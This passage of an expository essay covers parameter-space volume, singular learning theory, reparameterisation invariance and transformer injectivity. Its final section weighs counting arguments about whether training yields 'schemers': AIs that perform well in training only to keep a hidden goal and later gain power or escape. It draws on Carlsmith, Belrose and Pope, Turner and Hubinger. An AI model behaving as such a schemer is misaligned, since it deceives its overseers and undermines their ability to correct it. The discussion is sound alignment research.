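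A gap in percentage points also has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of error rates avoids this problem, but it shows a less consistent trend. With full-batch gradient descent, the ratio was higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three architectures on digits, and lower for all three on clothing. So it is unclear whether random sampling would ever catch up on digits.

Pakman and colleagues wanted to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and simulation methods from molecular physics. In many of the models Yang and colleagues studied, most low-loss networks generalised at least as well as carefully trained ones. In one example, though, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough. Dataset size may well explain much of the disagreement, but the two groups also used different networks and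 measured volume differently.

### Measuring the space around one network

Scherlis and Belrose start from a single trained network, which they call the anchor. Its local volume is the measure of the region around it where behaviour stays nearly the same. They compare behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one network's output probabilities depart from another's, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). The region contains every point reachable from the anchor in a straight line without exceeding that limit.

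To estimate its size, they pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. After k directions in a space of n dimensions, the estimate is

volume ≈ A/(nk) × (r₁ⁿ + r₂ⁿ + … + r_kⁿ)

where A is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. For a circle, n is 2 and A is 2π, so the formula gives πr².

With thousands or millions of dimensions, this estimate is nearly always far too small. For example, a region might be shaped like a stretched ball in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the region's edge, so r is nearly always about 1.4. The estimate is then 1.4 to the power of 1,000, or about 10¹⁵⁰ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. The true figure is 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10^1,000 times. The formula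 is still correct on average, because a few directions lie so close to the long axes that they contribute enormously, but these directions are too rare for random sampling ever to find one.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions in which the region is likely to be long. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, the preconditioner, to get v = Pu. They measure r along v and replace rⁿ in the formula with (r/|v|)ⁿ, which corrects for the uneven sampling. In the example, the ideal P shrinks the components of u along the short axes to a tenth and stretches those along the long axes tenfold. Every sample then gives r/|v| = 10, so the estimate is exact.

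Nobody knows the ideal preconditioner P for a real network. Scherlis and Belrose can build one from information that the Adam optimiser already stores about the gradient of each weight. Their method is extremely unlikely to overestimate the volume grossly, so the preconditioner that gives the largest volume is almost certainly the most accurate. By this test, the Adam preconditioner was much better than no preconditioner in their smallest network. Strangely, one built from the full matrix of curvatures was hardly better than none, and they are not sure why.

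They also measure the region with the initialisation distribution instead of ordinary volume, which can be infinite. In one of their datasets, for instance, some pixels are blank in every test image, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the network's behaviour on those images.

They tested the method on a 4,810-weight network that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and the language model Pythia 31M. They trained two versions of the image classifier, an ordinary one and a "poisoned" one whose loss also rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted its training data but generalised worse, and its local volume was smaller with or without the preconditioner. The volumes differed even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

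The poisoned network's smaller volume fits the volume hypothesis, since ordinary training doesn't produce poisoned networks. But for much of training its volume was larger than the ordinary network's, and it fell below only after about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning held back learning at first and caused overfitting later. The smaller volume also doesn't show that volume is why ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, because nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to get the separate images wrong, whatever the volumes are.

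### One in 10^360,000,000

Scherlis and Belrose define a trained model's local volume as the probability that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution would land in the region around it. For Pythia 31M, they estimate this probability at about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which they compare to picking one particular atom out of the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The surprisal is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each weight, which is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. This may be because the method still underestimates the volume, or because training moved many weights to values that are very unlikely under the initialisation distribution.

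Even an exact estimate of Pythia's local volume would not make the network surprising, because nobody found it by drawing weights at random. Any network that predicts text this well probably has a tiny local volume too. Testing the volume hypothesis requires comparing Pythia with other low-loss networks. If one of them generalised badly and had a local volume of 1 in 10^(3.61 × 10⁸), Pythia's would be 10^1,000,000 times as large, even though both volumes are tiny.

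Even that comparison could mislead, because a local volume covers only the region around one network. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a class of solutions can fill a lot of space if it has many members, even if the region around each is small. If there were 10^2,000,000 separate regions like the rival's for each one like Pythia's, regions like the rival's would fill far more space in total. Nobody knows how to count these regions in a language model.

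### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, asks instead how fast the volume shrinks as we tighten the tolerance. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is at most c above its minimum. For small c,

V(c) ~ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases, V also contains a power of log c.) A small λ means that the region shrinks slowly.

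Consider a model with two weights, both between −1 and 1, and three possible losses. The area of the whole square is 4.

| Loss | V(0.01) | V(0.0001) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w₁² | 0.40 | 0.040 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |

With the first loss, both weights have to be close to zero, and the region is a disc of area πc. With the second, w₂ doesn't matter, and the region is a strip of width 2√c. The third is the loss of a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ and should always output zero. This loss is zero if either weight is zero, so the solutions form a cross. The region around the cross is larger than the strip, but both have λ = 1/2 because the ratio of their areas grows only logarithmically as c shrinks. With N weights, λ is N/2 if the loss curves upwards in every direction. It is lower if the best solutions form a line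 or a surface, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains.

In Bayesian inference with n examples, the weight of the region around a solution is roughly e^(−F), where

F = nL + λ ln n

and L is now the average loss per example. Suppose that two solutions have the same loss, but one has λ = 100 and the other λ = 150. With a million examples, the posterior favours the simpler one by a factor of 10³⁰⁰. If the more complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001, however, it gains 1,000 from the first term of F and loses only 691 from the second, so it wins. With 100,000 examples it would gain 100 and lose 576, and the simpler one would win. *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as the quantity that determines which of several equally good solutions the posterior prefers.

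Researchers can't compute V(c) directly for a language model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimator they use for transformers:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of nearby networks − loss of the trained network)

Noisy gradient descent samples the nearby networks, a penalty keeps them close to the trained one, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If we ignore the penalty, each direction in which the loss curves upwards adds 1/2 to λ̂, and each perfectly flat direction adds nothing. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have used refined versions of the coefficient to track how attention heads specialise while a language model trains.

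Two solutions with the same coefficient λ can occupy very different amounts of space at a particular tolerance, as the strip and the cross do. Measurements of local volume and of the coefficient also give different results for language models. Scherlis and Belrose found that Pythia's local volume grows with the tolerance roughly as if λ were N/2, while earlier work on the coefficient consistently found lower values. They suspect this is because they used KL divergence instead of loss, or the initialisation distribution instead of ordinary volume.

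None of this shows that gradient descent prefers solutions with a low λ, since the theory is about Bayesian inference. Whether the theory's geometry also predicts what gradient descent selects is "a central open question", according to *Math for AI safety*.

### Where training departs from volume

Scherlis and Belrose explain why the strong version fails even within a single region. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another. In the posterior, networks are spread 10 times as widely along the flatter direction as along the sharper one. Gradient descent without noise shrinks the initial spread in a direction of curvature h by a factor of e^(−ht) after time t. At t = 0.1, the spread along the flatter direction is already about 20,000 times as wide, and the ratio keeps growing.

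Random noise can correct this if it is equally strong in every direction, because the networks then settle into a distribution that matches the posterior. But the noise from random batches is stronger in steeper directions. Some algorithms deliberately add the right kind of noise and would eventually sample from the posterior, but they would take unrealistically long for a deep network.

The basin version survives these objections, because it doesn't matter to that version where in a region the networks end up. It needs something else. Let A and B be two kinds of low-loss network, μ₀ the initialisation distribution, and d the average factor by which training has raised the probability of a network of each kind. Then

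P(A) / P(B) = μ₀(A) / μ₀(B) × d(A) / d(B)

For a language model, these factors have to be astronomically large, since training almost always reaches a low-loss region and random weights practically never do. The basin version requires the factors for A and B to be about equal. If A fills three times as much space as B, but training multiplies B's probability by a factor ten times as large as A's, B will turn up ten times for every three times A does. Scherlis and Belrose also consider a weaker claim, that the ratio of volumes influences the result more than the ratio of factors. Their experiments can't test this claim because they measured volumes and not the effect of training.

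Peleg and Hein's results suggest that the second ratio can matter a great deal, at least with a few images. The ratio may also depend on the optimiser. Scherlis and Belrose speculate that Adam and similar optimisers often generalise worse than plain gradient descent because they partly offset the architecture's tendency to give simple functions more of parameter space. On the digit task, however, Mingard and colleagues found only small differences between optimisers. They also found that changing the batch size altered the results with Adam, but that changing the learning rate could compensate.

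Direct comparisons of training with random sampling have used networks far smaller than modern language models. Pakman and colleagues used at most 600 images and 151,862 binary weights, and Mingard and colleagues had to approximate their random networks. For Pythia 31M, we have a rough lower bound on the volume around one network, but no figures for the alternatives the same training might have found.

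Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct measurement that works backwards from a trained network to the initial weights that would have led to the same behaviour. Those weights' share of the initialisation distribution is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, P_OPT from the earlier formula. This share includes the optimiser's effect, so there is no need to assume that training treats all regions alike. Checking each starting point would normally take a full training run, so they suggest using the training Jacobian instead, a matrix that records how a small change in each initial weight would change each final weight. The matrix describes only starting points close to the original one, so it could miss distant ones that lead to the same behaviour.

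## Which claims about measure survive a change of coordinates and training itself?

The size of a region of parameter space depends on how we write down the weights, even if we can measure it perfectly. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w between 0 and 1. If we spread probability evenly over w, the chance that w exceeds 0.5 is 0.5. But we could describe the same models by u = w², which also runs from 0 to 1. The models with w above 0.5 are those with u above 0.25, so if we spread probability evenly over u, the chance that w exceeds 0.5 is 0.75.

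This is Bertrand's paradox with weights in place of chords. An even spread over u gives w a density of du/dw = 2w, which favours large values. With many weights, the Jacobian determinant replaces du/dw and measures how much a change of coordinates stretches volume near each point.

### The same function in a bigger region

In ReLU networks, volume can be misleading even in fixed coordinates. We can multiply all the weights in one layer by a positive number α and divide those in the next layer by α without changing the network's function, just as we can rescale the weights of a single neuron. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, this multiplies the volume of a region by α^(n₁ − n₂). A network that connects 784 pixels to 100 neurons and those to 10 outputs has n₁ = 78,400 and n₂ = 1,000, ignoring biases. With α = 2, the volume grows by a factor of about 10^23,300, although the new region contains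 the same functions as the old one.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use this rescaling to challenge the idea, suggested by researchers since the 1990s, that flat minima generalise better. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected region of nearly constant loss around any minimum has infinite volume (unless a whole layer is zero), so all these minima are equally flat by that measure.

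For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, both positive, and we accept any product between 0.9 and 1.1. For a given w₁, the acceptable values of w₂ cover an interval of length 0.2/w₁. The region of acceptable pairs between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 therefore has an area of 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. The region between 10 and 100 has the same area, as does the region for each further factor of ten, so the total area is infinite.

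Flatness measured by curvature depends on how the weights are scaled. If we shrink the first layer's weights tenfold and enlarge the second layer's to match, the curvature along the first layer's weights grows a hundredfold. We can therefore make any minimum with nonzero curvature as sharp as we like without changing the function the network computes.

One reply, *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), repairs the measure by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the layer's weights. If the weights double, the curvature falls to a quarter and the squared size quadruples, so the product stays the same. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) objects that rescaling individual neurons can still change measures of this kind.

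Dinh and colleagues also showed that new coordinates can make a sharp minimum flat. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) replies that this comparison is unfair because it judges two parameter spaces by one shared standard, when each needs its own. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) explains how to set each space's standard with a metric, a rule for how long a small step is. When we replace w by u, the curvature at a minimum and the squared length of a step both change by the factor (dw/du)², so their ratio stays the same. This answers the objection about coordinates but not the one about rescaled layers, because rescaled networks are different points in one space and an ordinary metric still gives them different flatness. The choice of metric also remains open.

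The infinite volumes that Scherlis and Belrose found had a simpler cause: some weights, such as those attached to blank pixels, have no effect. Their method follows straight lines from the trained network. These lines soon leave the curved valley of the two-weight example, but they can continue forever along a weight that has no effect.

### Choosing a measure

Scherlis and Belrose's solution was to use the initialisation distribution. In the two-weight example, if both weights come from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, they land in the infinite valley about 1.3% of the time. New coordinates don't change this figure, as long as we convert the distribution along with the weights. For example, if a program draws w evenly between 0 and 1, half of its draws exceed 0.5, so half have u above 0.25.

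Real training runs draw their starting weights from this distribution, so its probabilities are frequencies that a developer could check. They still depend on the initialization settings. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the valley's probability drops to about 0.15%. They also leave out the effect of training.

The Jeffreys prior is a measure based on behaviour. Its density is proportional to √det F, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the model's output probabilities change as the weights move. If our one-weight model answers "yes" with probability w², then F = 4/(1 − w²), and the chance that w exceeds 0.5 is 2/3. If we use u = w² as the coordinate instead, then F = 1/(u(1 − u)), and the chance that u exceeds 0.25 is also 2/3.

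*Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* derives this prior by counting the distributions that an observer could tell apart, so it is spread evenly over behaviours. *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* notes that one could define many other measures that don't depend on coordinates. For a network, F also depends on which inputs we test.

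The Jeffreys prior gives every parameter setting of a ReLU network a density of zero. Rescaling the layers leaves the behaviour unchanged, so there is always a direction in which F is zero, which makes its determinant zero. To use the prior, we would first have to merge all the settings that compute the same function. Even then, *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) points out that the weight on directions that matter depends on the volume of those that don't. If 1,000 nearly irrelevant directions are each 1% longer in one region than in another, the first region gets about 21,000 times the weight. The paper argues instead for the prior under which a given number of observations would teach us most about the parameters. That prior doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates either, but someone has to choose the number of observations.

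A measure that spreads probability evenly over behaviours may also be a poor guide to training. Natural gradient descent uses F to move evenly through the space of functions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that it would have an extreme form of the weakness they suspect in Adam and would generalise badly.

Finally, we can assign probabilities directly to functions, representing each function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test inputs. Rescaled copies of a network then count only once, and the choice of coordinates no longer matters. We still have to choose the inputs and the probabilities, and the single-neuron example showed that counting functions equally can give very different results from drawing random weights. The two networks that draw the same skull would also count as one.

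The initialisation distribution seems the best starting point for predicting what a training recipe will produce, because the recipe uses it. The other measures are suited to different questions.

### Sets with no volume

If a set has measure zero in one smooth coordinate system, it has measure zero in all of them. A set has measure zero if we can cover it with boxes whose total volume is as small as we like, as we can with a point on a line or a curve in a plane. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches each small box by a finite factor, so the total can still be as small as we like. For example, the chance that w is exactly 0.5 is zero whether we spread probability evenly over w or over u.

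Claims that a set has measure zero can also survive training, even when claims about ratios of measure don't. If w starts evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the loss is w²/2, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies w by 0.9 at each step. After ten steps, every w is below 0.35, so the chance that it exceeds 0.5 has fallen from 50% to zero. The chance that w equals any particular number is still zero. With a step size of 1, however, a single step would send every w to exactly zero. A proof that training preserves sets of measure zero has to rule out collapses like this.

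### Why different prompts almost surely get different representations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, did this for transformers. They prove that a language model is almost surely (with probability one) injective, meaning that it never gives two different prompts the same last-token representation. This representation is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Many people expected transformers not to be injective, because some of their parts discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, can turn vectors of different lengths into nearly the same vector.

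For two prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their representations when the weights are θ. The prompts collide wherever h(θ) = 0. Nikolaou and colleagues show that h is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. This can fail for functions that aren't analytic, such as ReLU, which is zero for every negative input but not everywhere.

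So the proof needs just one setting of the weights that keeps the two prompts apart. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, switching off the blocks leaves only the embeddings of the last token and its position, which can be chosen to differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, an attention head can be set to carry information from the first mismatch to the last position.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^9,398 pairs of prompts. This number is finite, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero. Random initial weights therefore produce no collisions with probability one.

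A gradient step moves θ to φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. The step could break injectivity only by moving positive probability onto the collision set. The Jacobian determinant of φ is real-analytic too, and Nikolaou and colleagues find a value of θ where it isn't zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, φ is locally invertible and can't map a region of positive volume to a set of measure zero. The weights therefore still have a probability density after one step, and the same argument applies to any finite number of steps and any choice of batches.

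The proof assumes:

- a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length;
- a real-analytic activation function, such as tanh or GELU, and a small positive constant in layer normalisation that prevents division by zero;
- at least four embedding dimensions, and at least one attention head in each block;
- initial weights from a distribution with a density;
- gradient descent on the standard cross-entropy loss, with step sizes between 0 and 1;
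- exact real numbers.

Developers often depart from this list. Much training code initially sets biases to exactly zero, so the initial distribution has no density over the full set of parameters. Most language models are also trained with Adam, often with a cap on the size of the gradient. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to smooth optimisers such as Adam, assuming their updates don't collapse volume, but excludes capped gradients, hard projections of the weights and low-precision updates.

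Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models and found none among about five billion pairs of prompts. They then took the ten prompts with the closest representations and added every possible next token, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. Their algorithm SipIt recovered all 100 prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small. It works through the prompt one token at a time and needs the activations at every position, whereas the theorem concerns only the last position.

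Injectivity isn't evidence that training has achieved anything, because an untrained transformer is injective with the same probability. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause isn't missing information. That follows from their theorem, but the theorem doesn't imply that a linear probe can read a given fact. A representation can uniquely identify the prompt "Paris" without containing the city's latitude in any form that such a probe could read.

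### What probability zero leaves open

Training can approach a set of measure zero without ever reaching it. In the two-weight model, the exact solutions form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which has no area. Random weights almost surely miss this curve, but gradient descent moves towards it. Near w₁ = w₂ = 1, a step size of 0.1 multiplies the error by about 0.8 at each step, so 100 steps shrink it by a factor of about five billion. Larger networks with more weights than they need to fit their data can also have surfaces of exact solutions with zero volume. Zero volume does not imply that training is unlikely to find these solutions.

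Training could bring a model close to a collision in the same way. Nikolaou and colleagues mention that anyone can build a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, could nearly do this to two tokens that never occur in the training text. If their input embeddings shrink by 0.003% per step and nothing else changes them, the difference between them falls to about 10⁻¹³ of its original size after a million steps. In exact arithmetic the difference never reaches zero. But if the model adds these embeddings to position embeddings of ordinary size, a computer with 32-bit numbers will normally round both sums to the same result. Two prompts that differ only in those tokens then get identical representations.

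Other methods do set weights exactly to zero. One common way to apply an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, is to move each weight a fixed amount towards zero, stopping at zero if it would cross. If w is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the amount is 0.05, 5% of the probability ends up on the single point w = 0. Pruning also sets a network's smallest weights to zero. Neither method has to cause collisions, but the proof no longer rules them out. For example, if pruning removed every embedding weight of two tokens, the model couldn't tell them apart.

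A more basic limit is that computers can store only finitely many values. GPT-2 Small represents the last token by 768 numbers. With 16 bits each, there are at most 10^3,699 representations but about 10^4,814 prompts of 1,024 tokens, so some prompts must share a representation, whatever the weights. With 32 bits there would be enough representations for GPT-2 but not for Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts prompts of about 131,000 tokens. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives a related bound. If the model can't distinguish numbers closer than ε, prompts of m tokens can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different sequences, where d is the embedding dimension and r limits the size of the embeddings. These limits don't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact numbers, or the experiments, which covered a tiny share of possible prompts.

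Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, dealt with the same problem in the software that calculates gradients. Earlier proofs showed that this software is correct except on a set of measure zero. But the numbers a computer can store also form a set of measure zero, and Lee and colleagues construct a program for which the software is wrong at all of them. For networks with a bias for every neuron, they count weight settings instead of using measure, and show that the share at which the network has no derivative is at most n/|M|, where n is the total number of kinks in the activation functions and |M| is the number of values a weight can take. With 10,000 ReLU neurons, this bound is about two in a million for 32-bit weights and 15% for 16-bit weights. A similar count of collisions would be more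 informative about real models than a result that holds "almost surely".

In practice, the distance between representations matters more than whether they are exactly equal. Von Strauss defines the margin as the smallest distance between the representations of any two prompts in a set. Errors smaller than half the margin can't make two representations collide. Rounding each of d coordinates to a grid is therefore safe if the grid spacing is below margin/√d. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. With d = 4,096, spacings below about 0.000016 and 0.0097, respectively, are guaranteed to be safe, though coarser grids may also work.

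Rounding errors can be as large as these distances. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on the same prompts in two 16-bit formats. The representations differed by 0.0021 on average after the first layer and by 0.93 after the last. The comparison is rough because the model is different, but it suggests that changing the number format can move a representation further than the distance between two prompts' representations.

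Coarser rounding gave different results depending on what the researchers rounded. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead and found none at either precision. Both results can hold because rounding the weights produces a new network, which can still give different prompts different activations, while rounding the activations merges any that are close enough. Nikolaou and colleagues also say that rounding the weights more than doubled the smallest distance, but by their own figures it grew only 1.8-fold for Llama and 1.5-fold for Mistral at 4 bits. Von Strauss also found that raw distances grow with depth largely because the vectors get longer, so a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that prompts are easier to tell apart.

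Follow-up papers in 2026 mostly accept the theorem and extend it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts also give different output probabilities, and states that the proof inherits the same caveats, including finite precision. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) uses a similar construction to argue that steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, generally produces activations that no prompt would produce. Here too, a steered activation might still lie very close to one that a prompt does produce. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) treats the existence of a recoverable prompt as settled, but leaves open how the information is arranged and how that arrangement relates to the directions the model uses for prediction.

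## Do counting arguments about AI goals meet these requirements?

A counting argument treats an outcome as likely because more of the possible models have it. Whether one kind of model outnumbers another depends on the choice of measure. People still use counting arguments to predict that training will probably give future AI systems harmful goals, on the grounds that far more of the possible goals are harmful than harmless.

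### Carlsmith's count of schemers

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose an AI's goal is to print as many prime numbers as possible over the next thousand years, and it knows it is in training. Gradient descent would change the AI if it printed primes instead of doing its tasks, but by doing its tasks well it may keep its goal and get a chance to pursue it after training. The same reasoning would work for almost any other long-term goal.

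The counting argument builds on this:

1. A model that isn't a schemer earns high reward only if its goal is fairly specific, such as doing what the developers reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with any of a very wide range of goals.
3. So, in some sense, more of the possible high-reward models are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict version and doesn't rely on it, because training might favour one kind of model over the other. He relies more on a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so unless we have reason to think training won't produce them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "not especially principled". His overall estimate, which he says comes from his gut, is that training would produce a schemer about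 25% of the time under certain conditions.

Carlsmith assumes an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and has learned from long real-world tasks. The count also depends on good behaviour in training being an effective way to gain power. He doubts this because training may keep changing a schemer's goal even if it performs well, and the schemer may never get enough power to make the effort worthwhile.

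The odds on a schemer also depend on how strongly training favours each kind of model, as the earlier formula for two kinds of network shows. If schemers outnumber other high-reward models by 1,000 to one, but training is 1,000 times less likely to reach each of them, the odds are even. Carlsmith names some pressures that could make training less likely to reach schemers. A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking for chances to escape, and this extra reasoning might lower its reward. Before a model understands that it is in training, long-term goals will also lower its reward whenever they distract it from the task.

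### A parallel count that fails

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to a question with a known answer, whether training produces a network that generalises or one that only memorises its training examples. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises can do anything on new examples. More of the possible functions memorise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce a network that memorises.

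Belrose and Pope consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the training examples. A function drawn at random from these has about a 1 in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting at least half of the other sums right, which Belrose and Pope's software rounded to zero. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalise.

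Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that rules out the reply that networks can't represent the functions that memorise. In it, poisoned networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope object that both counts rely on the principle of indifference. They say the principle works for coins and dice only because people make them to behave that way, and only when the outcomes are described in the right way. A die could in principle come to rest at any angle, but spreading probability evenly over the angles would predict that dice often balance on a corner. They apply the same criticism to the hazy version, because there also seem to be many ways for a network to memorise and still train well.

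Belrose and Pope consider one way to rescue the argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others, and goals might qualify if an AI had a slot for its goal and a separate engine for achieving whatever was in the slot. Belrose and Pope think this design is unlikely, because an engine that could serve any goal would have to learn a great deal that is useless for the current one. They think a network instead learns many habits suited to particular contexts, and that its "goal" is a description people give to the resulting behaviour.

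Carlsmith replied that goals often do explain behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there. An AI that plans as people do would have goals in the same sense, and his argument is about AIs like that. If Belrose and Pope are right about how networks work, such AIs may be rare. That would make Carlsmith's starting conditions less likely to hold, but it would not determine how often an AI that meets them would scheme.

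Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the count can't establish that figure, because showing that the count gives no information about training doesn't show that the probability is low. They briefly give reasons to think that training works against schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. But they don't estimate how strong this tendency would be in a large model.

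### How much the failure counts against the method

Carlsmith answered that giving overfitting a substantial probability was not unreasonable before anyone had the evidence. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith would give Chinese food a high probability. We then learn that Bob spent some free time playing golf, though the city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Carlsmith thinks it isn't clear that this should much change our view of where Bob ate.

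Bob's choice of golf should somewhat change how likely we think he is to choose Chinese food. Suppose we think it equally likely that Bob picks venues at random and that he follows his tastes, and that if he follows his tastes, each cuisine and each pastime is equally likely. Before we learn about the golf, the probability of Chinese food is 62%. Golf is almost four times as likely if Bob follows his tastes, so learning about it lowers the probability of Chinese food to 46%. Belrose and Pope are right that a failed count should lower our trust in the next one, and Carlsmith is right that the probability can stay high. But the 46% depends on treating the three cuisines as equally likely, which is another use of indifference.

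A more important question is whether overfitting and scheming are similar enough for one to be evidence about the other. A network that memorises does badly on new examples of the same kind, so ordinary tests expose it. A schemer understands its tasks and does well on new examples as long as it sees no opportunity to gain power. The count of schemers leaves out models that do badly in training, and the rest have all learned the tasks.

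Carlsmith therefore asks critics to name a property that training favours and that non-schemers have but schemers lack. Consistent behaviour on old and new examples doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity might qualify, but some people argue that schemers have simpler goals.

One experiment offers some support to the critics. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin in random places in about 2% of the training games was enough to correct this. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay notes that an astronomical number of strange goals would also have fitted those games, and the agent learned none of them. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme. An agent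 that understood its training could have done well in every game whatever its goal, so moving the coin would not have distinguished one goal from another.

### Counting weights or programs

Alex Turner read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay and agreed about overfitting, but gave a different diagnosis. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024; "x-risk" means existential risk), he objects that these arguments are based on counting functions, when they should be based on how much of parameter space leads to scheming and how much doesn't. Random networks show that some functions take up far more of that space than others. Turner doubts that anyone can yet make this comparison for scheming, so he thinks the existing counts provide practically no evidence.

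His conclusion covers only models that learn from text and then from some human feedback. He sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals. Carlsmith's 25% is for models trained on long, real-world tasks, so both could be right about the kinds of training they have in mind.

Evan Hubinger, whose work Carlsmith cites extensively, agrees that counting functions is a mistake and says he never did it. In a talk, he compared possible models to Christians. In this analogy, there is essentially one Christ, who wants exactly what God wants. There are more Luthers, who follow the Bible, and a huge number of Pascals, who can care about anything as long as they fear punishment. Critics thought he was counting goals or functions, but Hubinger says he meant programs or settings of the weights.

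He illustrates the difference with data points that lie on a straight line. Suppose every possible model is a program of 1,000 bits, the rule for the line takes 100 bits, and a table of the points takes 600. A program with the rule can fill its other 900 bits with material that has no effect, like comments in computer code, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ of these programs. A program with the table has only 400 bits left for its answers elsewhere and for comments, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰. Programs with the rule therefore outnumber programs with the table by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, even though there seems to be only one way to learn the line and many ways to memorise the points. A count over programs predicts that learning will generalise, so Belrose and Pope's comparison doesn't refute that kind of count.

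We can try the same count on schemers. Suppose every capable program has a slot for its goal, and specifying the intended goal takes 50 bits. A schemer can have any goal in the slot, so schemers outnumber programs with the intended goal by a factor of about 2⁵⁰. But if scheming requires 60 bits of additional machinery, programs with the intended goal outnumber schemers by a factor of about 2¹⁰.

Nobody knows either number. Byrnes argues that the 60 should be close to zero, because we are already assuming a powerful AI, which must be able to plan and deceive. Carlsmith gives a reason to reduce the 50, which is that any capable model already has detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so it needs only enough bits to point to one of them. Pointing to one of a million concepts takes about 20 bits. He also guesses that schemers lose more from the extra reasoning than they gain from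 simpler goals. A measure that also gives less weight to programs that take longer to run would reduce schemers' advantage and could make the extra reasoning decisive against them, though Byrnes thinks the reduction may be tiny.

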